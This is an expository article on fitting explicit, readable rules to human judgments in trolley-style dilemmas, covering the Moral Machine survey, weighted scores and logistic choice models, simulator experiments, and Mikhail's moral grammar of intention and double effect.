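# Learning explicit rules that model human moral judgments in trolley-style dilemmas

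## Trolley dilemmas, the Moral Machine survey and what counts as a rule

A trolley-style dilemma is an imagined emergency in which someone is certain to die and the choice is who. Moral philosophers devised the best-known cases in the 1960s and 1970s to test moral principles, and psychologists later put them to ordinary people. In 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Within eighteen months it had collected about 40 million answers.

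With that many answers, researchers can look for rules behind the judgments. An explicit rule is a decision procedure whose features, weights or conditions a person can read and apply by hand. A feature is a property of a dilemma that a rule may use, such as the number of people on each side, their age, or whether the car must swerve. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts for or against sparing a side. A neural network trained on the same answers may predict them as well or better, but it uses thousands of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it predicted that one side would be spared. With an explicit rule, a critic can identify the feature, weight or condition that seems wrong.

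### The switch and the footbridge

Philippa Foot set out the original trolley case in "The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect" (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both can save five people by killing one, yet Foot expected most people to accept the driver steering towards the one man and to be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed.

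Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name in 1976, and her papers supplied the two cases that later experiments have used most. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track beside a very large man. Pushing the man off will kill him, but his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five.

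Under consequentialist theories, whether an act is right depends only on its outcome. Intervening leaves one person dead and five alive in both cases, so these theories support intervening in both. Under deontological theories, it depends on whether the act itself breaches a duty or violates someone's right. These theories can allow the switch and forbid the push, on the grounds that pushing a man to his death wrongs him in a way that redirecting a trolley does not.

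Most people's answers follow the second pattern, at least in direction. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected responses from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, which also offered the classic cases. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the switch drew more support in every country. The percentages vary much more than the ordering does. In a classroom experiment reported in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, 18% of students who read the footbridge case in their native language chose to push the man, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language.

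Pairs of cases like these can show that a principle matters, but they are a poor way to measure how much. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, ask whether people who refuse to push one man to save five workers would still refuse, and with the same confidence, if there were a million workers on the track. A rule has to predict people's judgments in such cases, so learning one requires data in which many considerations vary at once and conflict.

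### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each decision is a pairwise comparison, in which a participant sees two pictures of the same accident and clicks on the outcome they prefer. In one picture, the car stays on course and kills one group; in the other, it swerves and kills the other group. Every death is certain, and so is the identity of everyone involved.

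Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty character types: man, woman, pregnant woman, baby in a stroller, boy, girl, elderly man, elderly woman, large man, large woman, homeless person, criminal, male and female versions of an executive, an athlete and a doctor, dog, and cat. The two groups may both be pedestrians, or one may be the car's passengers, who die if the car hits a concrete barrier. Pedestrians may be crossing on a green signal, on a red signal, or where there is no signal.

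Each Moral Machine session has thirteen dilemmas. Twelve of them test six contrasts between characters, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth is entirely random. The software also randomly sets three more factors, making nine in all: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and what the signals show. The six contrasts allow 1,421,927 different line-ups, and the other three factors multiply these by eighteen. This gives roughly 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone will have seen the same one twice.

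To summarise the answers, the researchers computed an average marginal component effect, or AMCE, for each factor: how much changing one feature shifts the probability that people spare a group, averaged over the other features. For age it is

AMCE = P(people spare the group, if it is young) − P(people spare the group, if it is elderly).

*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) explains that the measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the feature makes no systematic difference. The 2018 value for age is 0.49. The dilemmas on age always set a younger group against an older one, so the probabilities of sparing each group add up to 1. A value of 0.49 therefore means that people spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

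Awad and colleagues give exact figures for age and for staying on course, and show the other seven effects as bars ordered by size. The bounds in this table come from that order.

| Factor | Side that people favoured | Global AMCE, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Species | humans over pets | above 0.49 |
| Number | more characters over fewer | above 0.49 |
| Age | young over elderly | 0.49 |
| Law | lawful over unlawful crossing | between 0.06 and 0.49 |
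| Social status | higher over lower | between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Fitness | fit over large | between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Gender | women over men | between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians over passengers | between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Intervention | staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

An effect of 0.06 is small, meaning that people chose to let the car continue about 53% of the time. The effects vary in strength between regions of the world, and Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the survey's trolley-type format. The nine numbers have nonetheless become a standard benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by the distance between their nine AMCEs and the human ones from 2018.

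The researchers also estimated the effect of each character, using the random dilemmas in which one character stands alone on a side. Replacing a lone adult with a girl raises the probability that people spare that side by 0.15, and replacing the adult with a cat lowers it by 0.16. A baby in a stroller raises it the most, and a criminal lowers it more than a dog does.

An AMCE depends on which dilemmas the survey includes, so it is not a constant of human morality. In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues consider what would happen if half of the dilemmas on age set young against young or old against old. In those dilemmas, each group would have a 50% chance of being spared. Averaging this with the original 74.5% for the young and 25.5% for the old gives about 62% and 38%, which halves the effect of age even though nobody's preferences have changed. The effect of number would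 stay the same, and the effects of swerving, of being a passenger and of crossing illegally would grow.

A list of AMCEs is also not a rule, because it gives only the average effect of each factor, and a rule has to determine a verdict when the factors conflict.

### Three forms of rule

Suppose an empty self-driving car with failed brakes is heading for two children crossing on a red signal. If it swerves, it will instead kill three elderly people crossing on green in the other lane. The children's age counts in favour of swerving, but the number of people, the law and a preference for staying on course all count against it.

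*A weighted score* adds up points for each side. In an invented example, the weights are 2.0 for each child, 0.8 for each elderly person, −0.6 for a group crossing on red, and −0.2 for a group the car can spare only by swerving. The children score 2 × 2.0 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 3.2, and the elderly group scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The children score 0.8 higher, so under this rule the car spares them.

*A clause with thresholds* is a set of conditions joined by "and". An example is "swerve if this spares at least two children and takes at most one more life than it saves". Swerving here spares two children and takes three lives to save two, so both conditions hold and the car swerves. A logical rule can contain several such clauses. The car swerves if at least one of them holds and otherwise stays on course.

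*An ordered list of priorities* works from the top down and stops at the first priority that distinguishes the two groups. If the list follows the order of the global effects, it puts humans before animals, then the larger number before the smaller, then the young before the elderly, then lawful pedestrians before unlawful ones. Both groups are human, so the first priority doesn't distinguish them. The second favors the elderly group, which has three people against two, so the list spares that group before age becomes relevant.

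So two of the rules save the children and the third lets them die, although a person could defend any of the three as a fair reading of what people care about. Varying the size of the elderly group shows where they part:

| Elderly people in the other lane | Children's lead in score | Weighted score | Clause | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | children | children | children |
| 3 | 0.8 | children | children | elderly |
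| 4 | 0.0 | tie | elderly | elderly |
| 5 | −0.8 | elderly | elderly | elderly |

Under the score, a large enough number of people can outweigh youth, and the weights set the rate of exchange. The clause also trades numbers against youth, but its verdict switches abruptly when the loss crosses the threshold. The ordered list makes no such trade, so one extra elderly person outweighs any advantage in age, and a hundred extra have no greater effect.

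Number has a larger AMCE than age, but the global averages in the first table are weak evidence of how people choose between a smaller group of children and a larger group of elderly people. In the dilemmas on number, one side is a copy of the other with extra characters added, and in the dilemmas on age, the two sides are equal in number. The conflict arises only in the random dilemmas, which make up one in thirteen. There are about three million of these, but only some pose the conflict.

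### From a score to a probability

Real people do not answer in unison, and the same person may waver. Researchers therefore usually turn a score into a probability, by means of a choice model: a formula that turns the features of the two sides into the probability that a person spares one of them. The commonest is the logistic choice rule:

P(spare side A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

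The probability depends only on the difference between the two values. If they are equal, it is 50%. The children's value is higher by 0.8, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. The probability is 83% with two elderly people in the other lane and 31% with five. For pairwise comparisons, the formula is also known as the Bradley-Terry rule, often written in the equivalent form e^A / (e^A + e^B), where A and B are the two values.

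Agrawal and colleagues fit this formula to Moral Machine data, as do Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. The weights are unknown, so a computer searches for the ones that make the observed choices most probable.

Clauses and ordered lists, as described above, give only a verdict. To get probabilities from them, a researcher has to add, for example, an error rate or a mixture of people who follow different lists.

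### Scoring a rule against people's choices

A rule with enough clauses could reproduce every answer in a dataset by storing them, but it would be useless on the next dilemma. Researchers therefore usually fit a rule on part of the data and measure its held-out accuracy, which is the share of the remaining decisions it predicts correctly. Agrawal and colleagues took about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car threatened two groups of pedestrians, fitted their models on 80% of them and tested on the other 20%. A weighted score with one weight per character type, plus weights for swerving and for crossing illegally, correctly predicted 76.3% of the held-out decisions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

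Whether an accuracy of 76.3% is good depends on how much people disagree. Suppose two dilemmas are each put to a hundred people, and ninety spare the left side in the first but only sixty do in the second. A model that is given only the dilemma, and not who is answering, does best by predicting "left" every time. That prediction is right for 150 of the 200 answers, so the highest accuracy such a model can reach is 75%.

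Accuracy also counts a prediction made with 51% probability the same as one made with 99%. The second common measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), is the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn positive case above a randomly drawn negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a model predicts the probability that people will spare the left side, and decisions to spare the left are the positive cases. It gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two decisions in which people spared the left, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two in which they spared the right. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order (0.6 against 0.7 is not), so the AUC is 0.75. The weighted score that Agrawal and colleagues tested reached an AUC of 0.826.

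### Prediction, psychology and ethics

A high score on either measure shows that a rule predicts judgments, but not that it describes how people reach them. The 69% in the example above could come from a population in which 69% of people always spare the children and the other 31% always spare the larger group. The weighted score would predict that split perfectly, even though each person follows a one-line rule without weighing anything. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents could have approached the task in quite different ways, from a complicated weighing of all nine factors to a simple policy of always letting the car drive on.

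Evidence about how people reach their judgments has to come from something other than the totals. Kim and colleagues looked at response times, using 22,451 judgments by 1,727 people in the United States. People took longer over dilemmas for which the fitted model gave each option a probability near 50% than over those for which it gave one option a high probability. Kim and colleagues read this as support for the idea that people trade values off against each other, with close trade-offs taking more effort. The finding fits that idea but doesn't prove it, because someone working down an ordered list would also be slow on a dilemma where the first few items decide nothing, and those may often be the same dilemmas.

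A rule's success at predicting people's judgments does not directly show whether anyone ought to follow it. An accurate model of the Moral Machine data has to give criminals and homeless people low priority, because respondents did. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues write that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others and are not suggesting that autonomous vehicles should discriminate on any of the survey's classifications. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving went further in 2017 and ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. The survey's global preference for sparing the young, an effect of 0.49, does not refute the commission, but it does suggest, as Awad and colleagues point out, that a government adopting such a ban will have to justify it to the public the first time a car kills a child to spare an adult.

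## Scoring the two sides of a dilemma by weighted features

The weights used to score the children and the elderly pedestrians were invented. To learn weights from real choices, a researcher first has to turn each dilemma into numbers.

### Encoding and comparing the sides

Suppose an empty car is heading for a man and two girls who are crossing on red. If it swerves, it will instead kill another man and an elderly man, who are crossing on green. Each side becomes a list of counts, one for each of the Moral Machine's twenty character types. Two more entries record whether the side is crossing on red and whether the car must swerve to spare it. The weights in this table are illustrative.

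| Feature | Left | Right | Left minus right | Weight | Contribution to the left's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Girl | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Elderly man | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Crossing on red | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Car must swerve to spare them | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The left side adds up to 2.1 and the right side to 1.1, a difference of 1.0. The logistic choice rule turns this into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.0), or about 73%, that a person spares the left side. There is a man on each side, so the weight assigned to a man does not affect the difference.

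Even encoding a dilemma as features involves moral choices. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a longer paper on the Moral Machine data than the one described earlier, treats crossing illegally as a yes-or-no property of a whole side, so three people crossing on red lower their side's score no more than one person would. Kim and colleagues count the people crossing on red, so three of them lower the score three times as much as one.

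### Fitting the weights

The standard method is logistic regression. The computer can start with every weight at zero, which gives each side a 50% chance. It then adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices, taken together, as probable as possible. Each decision pushes each weight by an amount proportional to

(outcome − predicted probability of sparing the left) × (left count − right count),

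where the outcome is 1 if the person spared the left side and 0 if not.

If the person in the example spared the right side, the first bracket is −0.73, because the model had given sparing the left a probability of 73%. This lowers the weight for girls by 1.46 units, raises the weight for elderly men by 0.73, and leaves the weight for men unchanged. If the person had spared the left, the weight for girls would have risen by only 0.54 units, because that choice already had the higher probability.

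The search ends when the pushes from all the decisions cancel out. At that point, the total number of girls the model predicts will survive across the training data equals the number participants spared, and the same is true of every other character. But a model can match these totals and still be wrong about particular combinations, such as girls who cross on red.

The weights also depend on how consistently people choose. If participants click carelessly, their choices drift towards 50:50 and all the weights shrink, even if their moral values haven't changed.

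### Shared features in place of characters

When every character has a separate weight, a choice about elderly women has no direct effect on the weight for girls. Kim and colleagues instead break the characters down into features that several of them share, such as female, old, doctor or non-human. They do this with a binary matrix, a grid of ones and zeros that records which characters have which features. Part of such a grid might look like this:

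| | Girl | Elderly woman | Female doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Young | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Doctor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the grid by the character counts gives feature counts. For example, a girl and two elderly women count as three females, one young person and two old people. The model then weights and adds these counts as before, so in this fragment a female doctor's value is the weight for female plus the weight for doctor.

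The full grid has 24 columns, for characters and for circumstances such as crossing on red, and 18 rows for the features they share. Sharing features leaves fewer weights to estimate, and every choice involving a female character helps estimate the weight for female. Kim and colleagues tested the benefit on small samples of 4 to 128 respondents. They fitted versions with and without shared features to each respondent's first eight judgments, and the version with shared features predicted the other five better. Their full model also estimates weights for each individual. The advantage of sharing features should shrink with millions of decisions, which are enough to estimate a separate weight for each character.

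### Duties, characters, or both

Agrawal and colleagues used 15,226,477 decisions between two groups of pedestrians and kept a separate weight for each character. They fitted three models to compare the influence of who is in danger with that of two duties. One duty lowers a side's score if the car must swerve to spare it, and the other does so if that side's pedestrians are crossing illegally.

| Model | Weights | Held-out accuracy | AUC |
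|---|---|---|---|
| Duties only | 2 | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Character values only | 20 | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Both | 22 | 75.6% | 0.814 |

They split the data by dilemma, so none of the test dilemmas appeared in the training data. The combined model has the same form as the score that reached 76.3% in their shorter paper.

The duties-only model has no information about who is on the road. Its only inputs are the car's direction (left or right) and the side the signals favour (left, right or neither), so it can distinguish only six situations. It still predicts 63.0% of choices. A model based on character values alone predicts more, and adding the duties to it raises accuracy by 3.7 percentage points.

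In the shorter paper by Agrawal and colleagues, predictions improved as the model distinguished more between characters. A model with the same weight for every character was right 57.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 63.0% with one weight for all humans and another for all animals, and to 73.2% with a separate weight for each character. Equal weights did poorly partly because they produce a tie whenever the two sides are equal in number, as the survey makes them in its dilemmas on age. Agrawal and colleagues call the values-only model "Utilitarian", but these results make the name look rather loose, since counting every person equally is closer to what utilitarians have traditionally meant and predicts these choices badly.

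The longer paper's supplement gives weights for a close relative of the combined model. This variant has extra terms for combinations of features, and its accuracy is 75.8%. Some of its weights are:

| Character or circumstance | Weight |
|---|---|
| Girl | 1.291 |
| Boy | 1.130 |
| Baby in a stroller | 1.034 |
| Woman | 0.865 |
| Man | 0.692 |
| Homeless person | 0.404 |
| Elderly woman | 0.365 |
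| Elderly man | 0.263 |
| Dog | 0.152 |
| Crossing signal | 0.950 |
| Car must swerve to spare them | −0.274 |

The fitting procedure dropped every weight that it could not distinguish from zero, including those for criminals and cats. The crossing signal matters a lot, as crossing legally when the other side is crossing illegally helps a group slightly more than having an extra woman in it.

These weights also allow a rough check of the shared features that Kim and colleagues use. A single weight for female implies that the gap between female and male is the same for every kind of character. In these weights, the gap is 0.161 between girls and boys and 0.173 between women and men, but 0.039 between female and male doctors and 0.249 between large women and large men. Replacing these gaps with one compromise value would shift a close prediction by a few percentage points at most, which is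 acceptable when data are scarce.

### What adding up assumes

In a plain sum, each additional victim of the same type adds the same amount. If one girl adds 1.291 to a side, five girls add 6.455. Each weight also stays fixed regardless of the other features, so crossing on red lowers the score by the same amount for a child as for a criminal.

The Moral Machine data contain clear exceptions to the fixed weights. In one dilemma from the shorter paper, the car is heading for a man crossing illegally and can swerve into a cat crossing legally. The combined model predicted that 69% of people would spare the cat, but only 31% did. The weights in the table above can produce such a mistake because the penalties for the signal and the swerve together lower the man's score by 1.224, more than his own weight of 0.692. Most respondents evidently didn't let those penalties outweigh a human life when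 the alternative was a cat.

Another test is to add the same person to both sides, which should not change the difference between their summed scores. When a car could either hit a girl crossing legally or swerve into an elderly woman, 89% of participants spared the girl. With an extra woman on each side, 87% did. When the girl was crossing illegally, adding a woman to each side lowered the figure from 66% to 53%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the law alone more readily than a group that includes an adult.

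The weights can also be too small to match people's preferences in simple dilemmas. When the choice is between one girl and one elderly woman, with no signals, and sparing the girl requires a swerve, the weights in the table give her a lead of 0.652, which means a 66% chance of being spared. Participants spared her 84% of the time. A girl may count for more alone than as one of five, so a single weight has to be a compromise. Agrawal and colleagues took a different view and later added a term for dilemmas that set the young against the old.

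### Value-of-life models from driving simulators

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) fitted similar scores to choices people made while driving a virtual car. The car approached two obstacles, one in each lane. There were seventeen possible obstacles, including objects, animals, people and groups, and one lane was sometimes empty. Participants had four seconds to choose a lane in one condition and one second in the other. After exclusions, 101 people made 909 choices in each condition.

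The researchers compared three models. A pairing model has a separate weight for each of the 153 possible pairs. It does not require a consistent ranking, and the fitted version contained a cycle that placed the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat. An obstacle model gives each obstacle one value and subtracts one obstacle's value from the other's. A category model has five values, for an empty lane, objects, animals, humans and groups. All three models also have weights for the starting lane and for a general preference for left or right.

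| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with four seconds | Accuracy with one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

In the obstacle model for the slower condition, a boy has a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5% chance that a driver spares the boy rather than the man.

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that a single scale of value describes such choices well. The pairing model's poor result supports this conclusion only weakly, because 909 choices provide about six per pair, too few to estimate 153 weights reliably. The high accuracy is also not evidence that drivers follow a finer scale than Moral Machine respondents do. Many trials were easy to predict because the choice was between a person and an animal or object, and the category model did almost as well without distinguishing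 a child from an adult.

The faster condition shows how inconsistent choices shrink the weights. When one lane was empty, participants hit the only obstacle in 2.8% of trials when they had four seconds and in 12.0% when they had one second. The range of fitted values fell by half with the shorter time limit. More frequent mistakes would produce such a drop, so it isn't evidence that people under time pressure care half as much about lives.

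In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested whether people choose differently in virtual reality than when reading text, in two experiments with 85 and 93 participants. They used a score similar to the Bradley-Terry rule, with weights for the victims' age and sex and for staying in lane. Age had the largest weights in both experiments, followed by sex. Participants spared children in about 90% of trials and elderly people in about 10%, with only small differences between formats. In the second experiment, however, participants valued elderly people more highly when they saw a realistic scene than when they read text.

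### Whether each further life counts the same

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), each of 189 participants drove towards one adult in one lane and a group of two, four or six in the other. Seven participants hit the group of two, twelve hit the group of four and seven hit the group of six. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018), which evidently describes the same experiment, reports that participants spared the larger group in 95.4% of trials and that its size seemed to make no difference.

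If each side's score were a plain sum of the weights of the people on it, group size should have had a very large effect. If 182 of 189 people spare two adults rather than one, the logistic rule gives each adult a weight of ln(182/7), or about 3.26. Six adults would then outscore one by five times that weight, or 16.3, and fewer than one driver in a million would hit the six.

However, mistakes could explain much of this gap. The earlier simulator study, which also gave people four seconds, had an error rate of 2.8%, and the same rate here would mean about five mistakes among 189 people. Once almost everyone spares the larger group, their choices also provide little evidence of how much one more life adds.

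Choices were more evenly split when participants could save a group only by driving into a chasm themselves. They sacrificed themselves in 52% of trials to save two people, 57% for three, 63% for four and roughly 70% for five, six or seven. Each extra person up to the fifth added between 0.2 and 0.3 to the log-odds used in the logistic rule, and further people added almost nothing.

The average can level off because everyone who was willing to switch has already done so, even if a sixth life is worth as much as the first. Bergmann and colleagues found that 20% of participants always saved themselves, 39% always sacrificed themselves, 17% switched to sacrificing themselves once the group was large enough, and the rest fitted none of these patterns. Under a plain sum, someone who values their own life at 3.5 strangers' lives will switch when the group grows from three to four. Faulhaber and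 colleagues add that some participants thought the car was too slow to kill anyone, which could have made the larger groups seem less different.

The same experiment gives some support to fixed weights. Participants mostly spared a child on the street over an adult on the sidewalk, and Faulhaber and colleagues found the pattern compatible with independent effects of age and location. But they had only three combinations to test this with.

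Evidence from non-driving dilemmas suggests more strongly that each additional life counts for less. In *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, Engelmann and Waldmann asked people how justified it was to save a group by an action that killed ten others. When the group would otherwise die, ratings were significantly higher for saving 20 or 100 people than for saving one, but did not differ significantly between 20 and 100. If lives were simply added up, the net gain would rise from 10 lives to 90 between those two cases.

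Spending shows the same flattening at much smaller numbers of lives. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people to imagine allocating government money to prevent deaths from flooding. For lives in their own country, participants gave an average of £13,175 to save one person, £2,972 per person to save five and £721 per person to save 32. The totals are about £13,200, £14,900 and £23,100, so they gave only 13% more to save five people than to save one. But these were hypothetical budgets for separate projects, and someone who gives nearly the same amount to save one person as to save five may still choose the five when a car must hit one group or the other.

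### Curves and changing weights

A score can allow for diminishing value and still be readable. For dilemmas about saving civilians and soldiers, *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* raises the number of survivors in each group to a power before weighting and adding them. With a power below 1, each further survivor adds less than the one before. The fitted weights also depended on consent. Participants thought it right to save the most soldiers when the civilians were willing to be at risk, and the fewest when the soldiers were willing.

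Another option is to multiply features. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, asked 25 students whether to sacrifice a coma patient so that the patient's organs could save up to ten people. They modelled the value of saving the group as

number of lives / (1 + K × D),

where D is the student's own rating of the patient's criminal record and K measures how strongly that rating affects the student. If K × D is 0, going from five lives to ten adds 5 to the value. If it is 1, the same change adds only 2.5. In a plain sum, the patient's record could raise or lower the total but could not alter what each further life adds. The formula fitted the students' choices closely, with an average R² of 0.96 (where 1 is a perfect fit), although a close fit alone doesn't show that a sum would have done worse.

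People may also compare options on a single scale without adding up individual lives. In *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, American students rated the value of people, groups and objects relative to a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. A model using those ratings closely matched the pattern of choices that British and Chinese students made in sacrificial dilemmas, once it allowed for any bias towards doing nothing, which was much stronger among the Chinese students. The result supports a common scale of value, but it doesn't show how a group's value depends on its members, because each group, such as five terrorists, had its own rating.

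## Rules about intention, means and side effects

A score based only on the victims and a penalty for swerving can't distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case. In both, five people die unless someone intervenes and sacrifices one. If everyone at risk is a man, the weights that Agrawal and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data give the five a score of 5 × 0.692 − 0.274 = 3.186 and the one a score of 0.692. The logistic choice rule then gives a 92% chance that a person sacrifices the one in either case, although people endorse the sacrifice much more often in the switch case. Different weights wouldn't help, because the inputs to the score are the same in both cases. A rule that separates them needs a feature that describes how the harm to the one man relates to the rescue of the five.

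### Mikhail's moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed a rule of this sort, modelled on linguistics. People can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, suggests that they judge acts in a similar way. He treats them as intuitive lawyers, who break a story down into acts that a court would recognise and then apply legal rules to those acts. The breaking down goes roughly like this:

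1. Put the events in order of time.
2. Work out which events cause which.
3. Mark the good and bad effects. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
4. Infer what the agent intends. Unless the story suggests otherwise, assume that the agent is pursuing the good effect. Events that bring it about are means, and any other consequences are side effects.
5. Label the acts in legal terms, such as battery (harmful contact with someone who has not consented) and homicide.

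The fourth step matters because the same movement can be an assault or an accident. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and strikes a person getting up from a chair. Observers may blame the striker more if they think he meant to hit the person than if they think he meant to answer a question.

Two rules then determine the verdict. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids harmful contact without consent. The principle of double effect makes an exception for an act with good and bad effects if the agent intends the good effect, does not intend the battery or any other bad effect as an end or a means, does more good than harm, and has no better alternative.

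Mikhail (2017), in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition*, diagrams the switch and footbridge cases as sequences of events. In the switch case, the bystander throws the switch, the train turns, and the five are safe before the train hits the man. Since this battery and the man's death both come after the rescue, neither can be a means to it, and double effect permits the act. In the footbridge case, the agent touches the man, throws him, and causes the train to hit him, and only then are the five safe. All three events are batteries and means to the rescue, so the act remains prohibited.

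The man's death counts as a side effect even in the footbridge case, because his body stops the train and the rescue would succeed even if he survived. A ban on intended killing would therefore permit the push, which is why Mikhail's procedure relies on battery.

Judith Jarvis Thomson added a harder case in 1985. In the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so a diverted trolley would still reach them if the body of a man on the loop did not stop it. The bystander does the same thing as in the switch case, but the five survive only if the trolley hits the man.

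| Case | Event that makes the five safe | Batteries among the means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | the trolley turns | 0 | permissible |
| Loop | the trolley hits the man | 1 | forbidden |
| Footbridge | the trolley hits the man | 3 | forbidden |

Mikhail compared the switch and the footbridge in an early experiment from 1998 (N = 40). Answers to the two cases differed significantly, with a chi-squared value of 29.0 against a 5% threshold of 3.84. With twenty answers per case, that corresponds to roughly 19 people permitting the switch and 2 permitting the push. Some participants were puzzled by their own answers. One wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

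Mikhail takes such remarks as a sign that people apply rules they are not aware of. If he is right, researchers have to infer the rules from people's verdicts, because people cannot state them when asked. But verdicts on only two cases fit several rules, including double effect and a simple dislike of pushing people.

### The loop case in 42 countries

The loop case can help separate those two explanations because nobody pushes anyone in it. Awad and colleagues included it in their 42-country survey, in which each visitor answered all three cases in random order. Averaged over countries, 72% endorsed the sacrifice in the loop case, compared with 81% for the switch and 51% for the footbridge. The three cases ranked in the same order in every country.

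The drop from 81% to 72% suggests that people care whether the man's body is the means of rescue, even when the agent only throws a switch. But Mikhail's procedure groups the loop with the footbridge, and respondents placed it closer to the switch. In the log-odds that the logistic rule uses, the percentages for the switch, loop and footbridge are 1.45, 0.94 and 0.04. Making the man's body the means lowers the log-odds by about 0.5, and going from the loop to the footbridge lowers them by another 0.9. Psychologists usually attribute much of the second drop to *personal force*, meaning that the agent's own muscles deliver the harm. A weighted score with penalties of 0.5 for using someone as a means and 0.9 for pushing would reproduce the averages, although the footbridge also differs from the loop in other ways, such as the large man not starting on the track.

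Those penalties would fit some countries better than others. Among countries with large samples, the gap between switch and loop was similar, but the gap between loop and footbridge varied. Overall willingness to sacrifice also varied, and was higher where people can easily leave old relationships and form new ones (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 for the three cases). Awad and colleagues argue that the universal order reflects basic cognitive processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a 2025 paper, objects that they offer no evidence for this, and a shared order could have other causes. The respondents also had a lot in common. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75% were men and 75% were younger than 32.

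Other studies also found that pushing matters a great deal. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) found an effect of personal force in all the cultural clusters it compared. The evidence that personal force matters more when the harm is a means was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters. *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) pooled 101 results from 24,058 participants and estimated the effect of means against side effect at 1.59 in log-odds, enough to move approval from 50% to 83%. This is about three times the penalty that the loop case implies, but the effect depended mainly on whether the agent made personal contact with the victim. Some studies without such contact found no effect.

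### Inferring what the agent intended

Mikhail's procedure starts from the presumption that the agent means well, and it returns a yes or a no. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) replace both the presumption and the yes-or-no answer with probabilities.

One test for intention is counterfactual. The modeller draws a diagram that links the agent's options to their effects and gives each effect a value for the agent, such as 5 for saving five people and −1 for one death. Throwing a switch has a small negative value. A computer finds the best plan, deletes one effect from the diagram, and finds the best plan again. If the plan changes, the agent intended that effect.

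In the switch case, the agent would still throw the switch if we deleted the collision with the one man and his death, so both are side effects. Deleting the five people removes the reason to act, so the agent intends to save them. In the loop case, the agent intends to hit the man, because without the collision the trolley would run on into the five and throwing the switch would be pointless. The agent does not intend to kill him, because deleting only his death leaves the plan unchanged. This matches Mikhail's distinction between battery and homicide.

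The test applies to whole plans. In one example, one person is on the main track, five are on a side track, and an empty branch with its own switch leads off the side track. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but the agent may intend to throw the second and save everyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people to judge the first throw permissible when the agent intends the second, but they did not test this prediction.

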